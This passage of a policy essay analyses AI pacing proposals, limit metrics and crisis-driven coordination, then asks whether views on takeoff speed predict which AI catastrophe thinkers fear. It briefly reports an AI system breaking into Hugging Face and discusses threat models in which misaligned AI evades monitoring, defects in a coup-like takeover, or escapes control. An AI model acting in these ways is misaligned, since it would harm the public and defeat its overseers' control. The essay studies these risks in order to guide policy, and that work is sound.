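A threshold only helps if people can agree that a model has crossed it. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, so disagreement can delay action even when the rule was written in advance. Because the company also chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results, it can adopt such a policy quickly, but it can also abandon the policy quickly, or revise the threshold if competitors seem to be getting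 ahead.

Government access before release helps officials notice problems, because they can look for dangerous abilities before criminals have the model. But access 30 days before release may come months after the developer has started using the model for its own research, so access during development would be better. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have nearly the same access as employees, and a White House accord has advocated similar steps across the industry.

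Governments would need staff who could use what they learned. Chatham House contrasts the €1 billion that the AI Act set aside for implementation and enforcement with an estimated $527 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 alone. It says regulators rely largely on what developers report about themselves. More money would help, but not immediately, because it takes time to hire people who understand the systems.

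GovAI recommends that governments develop tools for verifying international agreements before they need them, and prepare a way to shut down high-stakes research experiments. Preparing early seems right, because negotiators can draft a pause in a weekend, but designing, testing and installing equipment to monitor a data center takes longer.

### The proposals to slow down

By late 2026, leaders at two of the main developers were proposing to slow the technology as well as speed up the response to it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He wanted embedded evaluators at every company, limits on the pace of development set jointly by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China on safety while the United States kept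 its export controls. Major developers backed the call, while policymakers struggled to reach a consensus, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Companies can evidently agree in public much faster than governments can, although endorsing an essay does not commit them to act on it.

Amodei went further in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

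The speed limit is a waiting period between training a frontier model and using it to improve the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will voluntarily start with 14. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day waiting period absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that a runaway process might need six more generations of Claude. The waiting periods would then add at most 84 days. Waiting periods of 60 to 90 days, as proposed for the law, would add 12 to 18 months.

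Häggström is right that a two-week wait does little at today's pace. If a new model arrives every four months, researchers lack the newest one for only about an eighth of the time, and they can keep using the previous model meanwhile. In an intelligence explosion where each generation took 20 days, they would lack it for 70% of the time. A 90-day wait would make 20-day generations of this kind impossible, because no model could help build its successors until it was three months old. A fixed delay therefore has more effect when institutions are in most danger of falling behind. Its effect also depends on what counts as a new frontier model, since a developer could release many small improvements that each seem too minor to qualify.

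Anthropic calls its 14-day period an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that it could get longer. But a company that waited a long time would fall behind if its rivals didn't join in. With the best public models nearly tied, Anthropic may lose a large part of any lead it has even with the six-week delay. Amodei wants a law because of this usual coordination problem.

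Congress may not pass such a law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Amodei also wants any federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, so that states can go further. Mowshowitz supports this position in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). It helps when time is short because a state can act while Congress is still debating. The drawback is that companies might have to follow dozens of different rules.

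Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They want limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, and would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argue that people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

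The education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could be strict. But it could also be nearly meaningless, depending on who sets the limits and who decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Rivals can accept a vague proposal more easily, but they then have to do the slow part of the negotiation later.

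### What should a limit measure?

Limiting the pace of AI progress requires a way to measure it, and OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about which measure to use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A laboratory wouldn't cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI well enough.

Loss has some advantages. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, agrees that it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes a METR commentator who thinks measuring loss is much better than measuring computing power, because developers have been getting more out of the same amount of computing.

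But loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss could block a weaker model and allow a stronger one. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and o3 had one of about 0.90, yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index and GPT-4.5 only 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but not o3. Similarly, the scores of three versions of Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss.

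Kaplan has two further objections. A developer could easily avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. And if only pretraining were limited, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. A more basic difficulty is that each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so they would need a common test before one limit could apply to all of them.

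Kaplan would add three measurements, checked by embedded auditors: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade safety monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but they aren't easy to use either. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was so uncertain that if the limit were a doubled pace, a company could argue for months about whether it had reached it. And the finished model's capability can be measured only once the potentially dangerous model exists.

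The two positions are closer than they sound, because Pachocki never proposed using loss alone. A sensible combination would use loss as an early warning. Kaplan says that a low loss tends to guarantee a minimum level of capability but doesn't limit how capable the model can be. So a low loss during training could require a developer to pause for fuller tests, but a high loss wouldn't exempt the developer from those tests.

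### Waiting for a crisis

Slower progress gives governments more time, but they may not use it. Chatham House suggests that durable international rules for AI may emerge only in a crisis, when inaction is clearly worse than coordination. Without a crisis, the United States has little reason to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home. China can't accept inspections that would expose its companies' model weights and training methods. International bodies that work by consensus tend to agree only on what their least willing member will accept.

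Christiano suggested that there may be no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, so displacement might never produce a crisis. A gradual takeoff could therefore leave plenty of time for a decision that nobody ever feels forced to make, which is a weakness in the idea that slower is always safer.

The Cuban Missile Crisis shows how a frightening event can speed up agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline between their leaders about eight months after the crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests within ten months. But they had been negotiating about tests since 1958. The crisis gave them a reason to finish those talks, and they would probably have needed much longer if they had started from nothing.

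Whether a crisis comes in time depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a serious but survivable AI accident happens when AI is still three years of progress, at the old pace, from the point where people could no longer correct their mistakes. Governments then need nine months to respond. At double the old pace they have 18 months and finish with nine to spare. At ten times the pace they have less than four months and finish far too late. In general, they succeed only if

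pace multiplier < progress remaining ÷ response time,

which in this case is 36 ÷ 9, or 4. The best pace for cooperation might therefore be fast enough to alarm people but slow enough for them to do something about it. Nobody can plan on getting it.

A crisis can also push countries apart. The Soviet Union's boasts about its missiles led the United States to build more of its own. If an AI system attacks a power grid and each country suspects the other, both may decide they need better AI immediately. Chatham House points out that governments increasingly disagree even about basic facts, while companies hold much of the evidence about what their models can do. An incident is more likely to lead to cooperation if both sides can quickly establish what happened. The new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents could help with that, and such a hotline is easiest to set up before a crisis.

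There is already some evidence of a milder version of this effect. After an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, AI companies asked for rules that would apply to all of them. But what followed was mostly essays and voluntary commitments, which suggests that an incident this small can prompt discussion of shared rules without being enough to get them adopted.

### Could AI speed up government?

AI might also make institutions faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building AI tools for negotiation, forecasting and advice now, so that they are widely used before an intelligence explosion. They also want governments to remove bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced AI. An official with a good AI assistant could read every incident report on the day it arrived, compare hundreds of draft rules, and check a company's records for signs that it was breaking an agreement.

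The steps that don't speed up limit the gain. Suppose research and drafting take 40% of a two-year government process, and consultations, meetings and votes take the rest. If AI did the research and drafting instantly, the process would still take more than 14 months. To keep up with technology moving ten times as fast, the government would have to finish in about ten weeks, so it would have to shorten the consultations, meetings and votes too. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that even with superintelligent advisers, decisions would still have to wait for people to think and for institutional schedules.

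Some of this waiting is easy to cut, such as the weeks before a committee's next regular meeting. Other delays give people time to object or change their minds, and cutting them makes a government fast in the way the Commerce Department was in June. One compromise is to let a regulator halt a dangerous project immediately, but only for 30 days unless a court or legislature extends the order. Officials could then act on incomplete evidence without making their first guess permanent. The legislature would have to grant this power before takeoff, because the law would have to go through the normal legislative process.

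Governments that let AI make decisions so they can keep up could cause the displacement they were trying to prevent. An official with ten minutes to approve a 500-page recommendation isn't really deciding. The few companies a government is trying to regulate might also supply its advisers. AI therefore seems safest for finding problems and checking compliance, where people can test its work against other evidence, and most dangerous when it replaces the people who have to agree.

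## Do beliefs about takeoff speed predict where people locate the catastrophe?

One would expect people who foresee a fast takeoff to locate the catastrophe in technical failure, and people who foresee a gradual one to locate it in failed coordination. If AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in a few months, developers get few chances to correct a mistake and competition has little time to replace people, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the leading system is aligned. If the same change takes twenty years, developers can find and fix many faults by trial and error, while rivalry between firms and states keeps reshaping society.

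If beliefs about takeoff speed strongly predict where people think the danger lies, those views may be based almost entirely on forecasts about speed, and new evidence about speed should change them.

Some writers build a link between speed and cause into their categories. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risks, such as an abrupt takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions add up until society can't recover. The second category draws attention to neglected risks. But speed and cause need separate labels, because a flash war is abrupt even though its causes are structural, and a misaligned AI could gather influence for years before acting.

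### Six thinkers

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the clearest case of someone who pairs fast takeoff with technical failure. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk that he co-wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts that AI with human-level generality will lead quickly to superintelligence. It notes that Go programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within about a year. It argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that if anyone builds one with current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. This argument hardly depends on how many companies are trying to build one.

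Jan Kulveit fits the other half of the pattern, although *Gradual Disempowerment* argues only that incremental progress would be enough for people to lose control, not that progress will be incremental. Andrew Critch doesn't fit the pattern, because he blames competition however fast takeoff is.

The economist Robin Hanson doesn't fit the pattern either. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that AI would improve through many firms that trade with and copy one another, and that no single project would suddenly outgrow the world. He wasn't forecasting slow change, since his book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy of emulated human brains that doubles about every month. He also doubts that AI poses a special danger, and sees much of the worry as an old fear that descendants will have different values.

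In early 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo withdrew his argument about leads in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He wrote in the same review that the most likely catastrophe was perhaps a version of Christiano's second scenario, in which many automated systems fail together. In the comments, he explained that he meant AI systems would choose a moment to defect and launch something like a coup. Although he was analyzing a takeoff that might last several years, the danger he named was misaligned AI. By November 2026 he expected a much faster takeoff and still named that danger.

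| Thinker | Expected speed | Expected number of actors | Main cause of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2025 | Fast | Several developers, any of which could be fatal | AI with the wrong goals |
| Christiano, 2018–19 | Gradual | Many | AI that isn't intent aligned, with competition making it worse |
| Christiano, 2026 | Quite possibly under a year | Several companies, plus states that might steal from them | Loss of control over AI |
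| Critch, 2021 | Any | Many | Competition and failed cooperation |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Several years, as an assumption | Many AI systems, with one developer possibly far ahead | Misaligned AI systems acting together |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Fast | A few American companies and China | Misaligned AI, unless developers slow down |
| Kulveit, 2025 | Incremental progress is enough | Many | Displacement of people from the economy, culture and government |
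| Hanson, 2008–16 | Rapid growth without a sudden winner | Many | Doubts a special AI catastrophe |

Based on their latest views here, four of the six match the pattern: Yudkowsky, Christiano, Kokotajlo and Kulveit. This is weak support, because if each had a 50% chance of matching by luck, at least four would match about 34% of the time. The six are also a poor sample of everyone who has thought about AI risk, since they are well known partly for defending distinctive positions.

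### Christiano in 2018 and 2026

Christiano is the most informative case because his forecast changed so much. In 2018 he argued that takeoff would probably be slow, judging its speed by how quickly world output doubles. His 2019 scenarios assumed that developers had failed to solve intent alignment. So even then he broke the pattern, because he expected a gradual takeoff but still put alignment at the center.

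In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on November 16, Christiano estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers proceed at full speed. At the time, he headed the Alignment Research Center and had just joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen.

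These figures are roughly consistent. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. If that 50% applies to the cases in which superintelligence arrives, the risk within the year is about half of one third, or 17%.

Christiano's forecast concerns the speed of takeoff as well as its start date. Takeoff begins at roughly human level, so superintelligence by November 2027 would mean a takeoff of about a year or less. That would probably count as fast by his 2018 test too. An economy growing at 3% a year grows by less than 13% in four years, so unless the effects took years to spread, output would double in one year before it had doubled in four. He still puts two-thirds of his probability on superintelligence taking longer than a year, even without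 a slowdown, so he has not moved fully to the fast-takeoff view.

Christiano's view of where the danger lies changed much less. He still expects people to lose control of AI systems whose goals they failed to get right. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AI will work out the answer during the intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz writes that "except for the timing" this picture is remarkably close to one Christiano might have given in 2016. Mowshowitz is guessing rather than comparing texts, but Christiano's writings from 2018 and 2019 mostly support the guess.

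Christiano's explanation of why stopping would be hard has changed. In 2019 the problem was that states that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In 2026 he emphasizes weak security. If a company delays using a very powerful system because it finds signs of danger, somebody may steal the system or the methods for building it and then run it with less caution. The company would have lost its lead without making anyone safer, and it may foresee this and decide not to delay. Christiano therefore wants developers to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets.

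Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes this as an addition to the standard story of companies racing each other. The addition is serious because it applies even if the American companies agree to stop. Suppose three companies pause with dangerous models in storage, and each has an independent 30% chance of having its model stolen during the pause. The chance of at least one theft is about 66%. Each company can improve its own security, but it can't rely on its competitors to do so.

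Weak security is partly a technical failing and partly a coordination problem. It would matter far less if no rival state wanted to steal the models, or if the stolen models were reliably aligned. So rivalry remained part of Christiano's account after he came to expect a faster takeoff, but it now takes the form of theft during a few critical months rather than years of economic competition.

Christiano's case counts against the expected pattern because he feared technical failure before he expected a fast takeoff. A survey of AI researchers in November 2026 would miss this, since it would record only that he held both views, which fits the pattern. One person's history can't settle the matter. He also saw seven years of new evidence about how AI systems behave, and nobody knows what he would fear in 2026 if he still expected a gradual takeoff.

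### Different odds, similar plans

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed mainly about how likely a software intelligence explosion is. Erdil put the chance of one within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

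Patel had expected a debate, but they agreed on a lot. Both thought that even the lower probability was high enough to require a workable plan, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it will need a global treaty. Suppose an intelligence explosion without a plan has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a good plan halves that chance. The plan then reduces total risk by 3 percentage points if the chance of an explosion is 20%, and by 7.5 points if it is 50%. Either reduction would justify a great deal of effort, so the odds of an explosion matter little here.

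They disagreed more about timing. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, while Kokotajlo wants AI companies to slow down substantially because he thinks people will otherwise probably lose control. They also disagreed about how well AI systems would treat people they vastly outnumber and outthink, and about how reassuring it is that current systems mostly seem nice. Those last two questions are about alignment and can't be settled from either forecast of takeoff speed.

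But people can agree on a remedy without agreeing on the cause, and those who blame technical failure often ask for coordination too. Bensinger and colleagues call for an aggressive policy response to a danger they describe almost entirely in technical terms. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains the reasoning of Kokotajlo's group. Making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, because nobody is close to knowing with confidence how to align superintelligence. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States probably can't get those years without an international agreement.

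Expecting fast progress can even make coordination seem more urgent. Jurkovic's *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody intervenes. It advises most nontechnical people working on AI safety to spend the next 6 to 12 months seeking a pause or much slower development by persuading AI companies directly, lobbying California, or, if there is a much worse incident, lobbying the federal government. The fast forecast changes which institutions seem worth approaching, since only some could act in time. A researcher who looked only at people's recommendations would wrongly classify Jurkovic, Lifland and Yudkowsky as coordination-centered.

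### What surveys have measured

None of the surveys discussed here tests whether beliefs about takeoff speed correlate with beliefs about the type of catastrophe. The most relevant is Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they contacted 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other".

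The scenarios were a single hostile superintelligence that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, each of Christiano's two scenarios from 2019, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The median estimate for each was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The median respondent gave 50% in total to the three scenarios about misaligned AI. Respondents disagreed widely and were unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

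Since entering the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario. This could reflect a move away from fast takeoff, but Clarke and colleagues warn that respondents may simply have come to think that other disasters would happen first. The scenario combines speed, a single winner and misalignment, so a lower estimate doesn't show which part people had come to doubt. The survey also had no option, except perhaps "other", for someone who expected a fast race to end in a rushed and badly aligned system.

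*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives more detail about researchers' reasoning. It draws on interviews with 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, researchers feared that it would make all the other risks worse, and in 17 they feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Concentration of power came up in six interviews, and commercial pressure against safety in three.

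This suggests that people who take fast progress seriously don't worry only about alignment, since institutions falling behind is partly a failure of coordination. But Field and colleagues didn't compare the fears of people who expected an explosion with those of people who didn't. The 182 researchers they invited weren't a random sample. With only 25 interviews, a difference of two or three people could easily be chance.

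Larger surveys ask about one side of the question or keep the two sides apart:

- In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29% of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct and 50% thought it unlikely. Respondents also judged an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the dangers of highly advanced AI. The survey lists the two sets of answers separately. If the same people answered both questions, somebody could still compare them, though this would leave out coordination.
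- For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers asked some participants about extinction from AI in general and others about extinction from an inability to control it. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody can tell how much of one person's fear came from loss of control.
- In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose up to three top concerns for 2025–2030 from 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralization of power with 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities received 21.6%. These are types of harm, and a race or a technical failure could lead to any of them.

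### Why a correlation could mislead

Even if a survey found the expected correlation, beliefs about speed might not be causing beliefs about danger, because people who work together tend to absorb several opinions at once. Suppose there are two communities of 100 people each. In one, 80% expect a fast takeoff and 80% blame technical failure, and in the other both figures are 20%. Suppose also that the two beliefs are unrelated within each community. If a researcher combines the communities, 68% of those who expect a fast takeoff blame technical failure, compared with 32% of the rest, entirely because of which community they belong to.

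Real communities do differ this much. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, while academics' was 3.27. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, many from one fellowship, and none of its nine statements was about takeoff speed. In the later interviews, researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One PhD student said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being mocked as crackpots, and a researcher at an AI company thought they could lose funding.

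The definition of takeoff speed could also create or hide a correlation. Sarma and colleagues describe slow takeoff as continuous and observable progress that may still be faster than exponential, and fast takeoff as a discontinuous jump. Someone who expects a smooth intelligence explosion lasting six months would answer "slow" under that definition and "fast" under one based on calendar time. Many people also confuse how soon takeoff will start with how long it will last, but a person can expect a ten-year takeoff beginning next year or a one-month takeoff beginning in 2060.

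The most important confounder is probably how hard people think alignment is. Someone who thinks it is extremely hard will fear technical failure at almost any takeoff speed. AI Impacts lists both Christiano and Yudkowsky as probably endorsing the argument that highly competent AI with bad goals would control the future, although the two disagreed about takeoff speed for years. Someone who thinks alignment is easy will mainly fear what people do with AI and to one another. Views about alignment may also affect forecasts of takeoff speed, because AI that cheats on its research tasks would speed up research less.

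### A survey that would settle it

A better survey would replace "fast" and "slow" with separate questions about how many months takeoff will last, whether it will include sudden jumps, and how many developers will be within three months of the leader halfway through. To learn where respondents locate the danger, it could ask them to estimate the total risk of catastrophe, then to estimate it again supposing that all developers could agree to pause for a year and check that everyone complied, and once more supposing instead that every AI system reliably tried to do what its operators wanted, at an extra cost of 10%. It should also ask how hard they think alignment is and where they work.

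Researchers would need about 85 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3, and about 194 for the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. They would need even more to check whether the correlation held within each community, and would have to recruit from AI companies, universities, governments and several schools of thought about safety.

Researchers could learn more by asking every respondent about the same imagined futures. Each person would estimate the risks for a six-month takeoff and a ten-year one, first with a single leading developer and then with four close rivals. If the same people blamed alignment failure much more in the six-month cases, the difference couldn't come from their employers or friends. It would show that they believe speed changes the main danger, though not that they are right.

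November 2026 also provided a natural experiment. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the AI Futures Project, Christiano, Patel and others shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic. Researchers could ask people whose earlier views are on record how far their forecasts moved and what they now fear most. If beliefs about speed determine where people locate the catastrophe, those who moved furthest toward a fast takeoff should also have moved furthest toward fearing technical failure.
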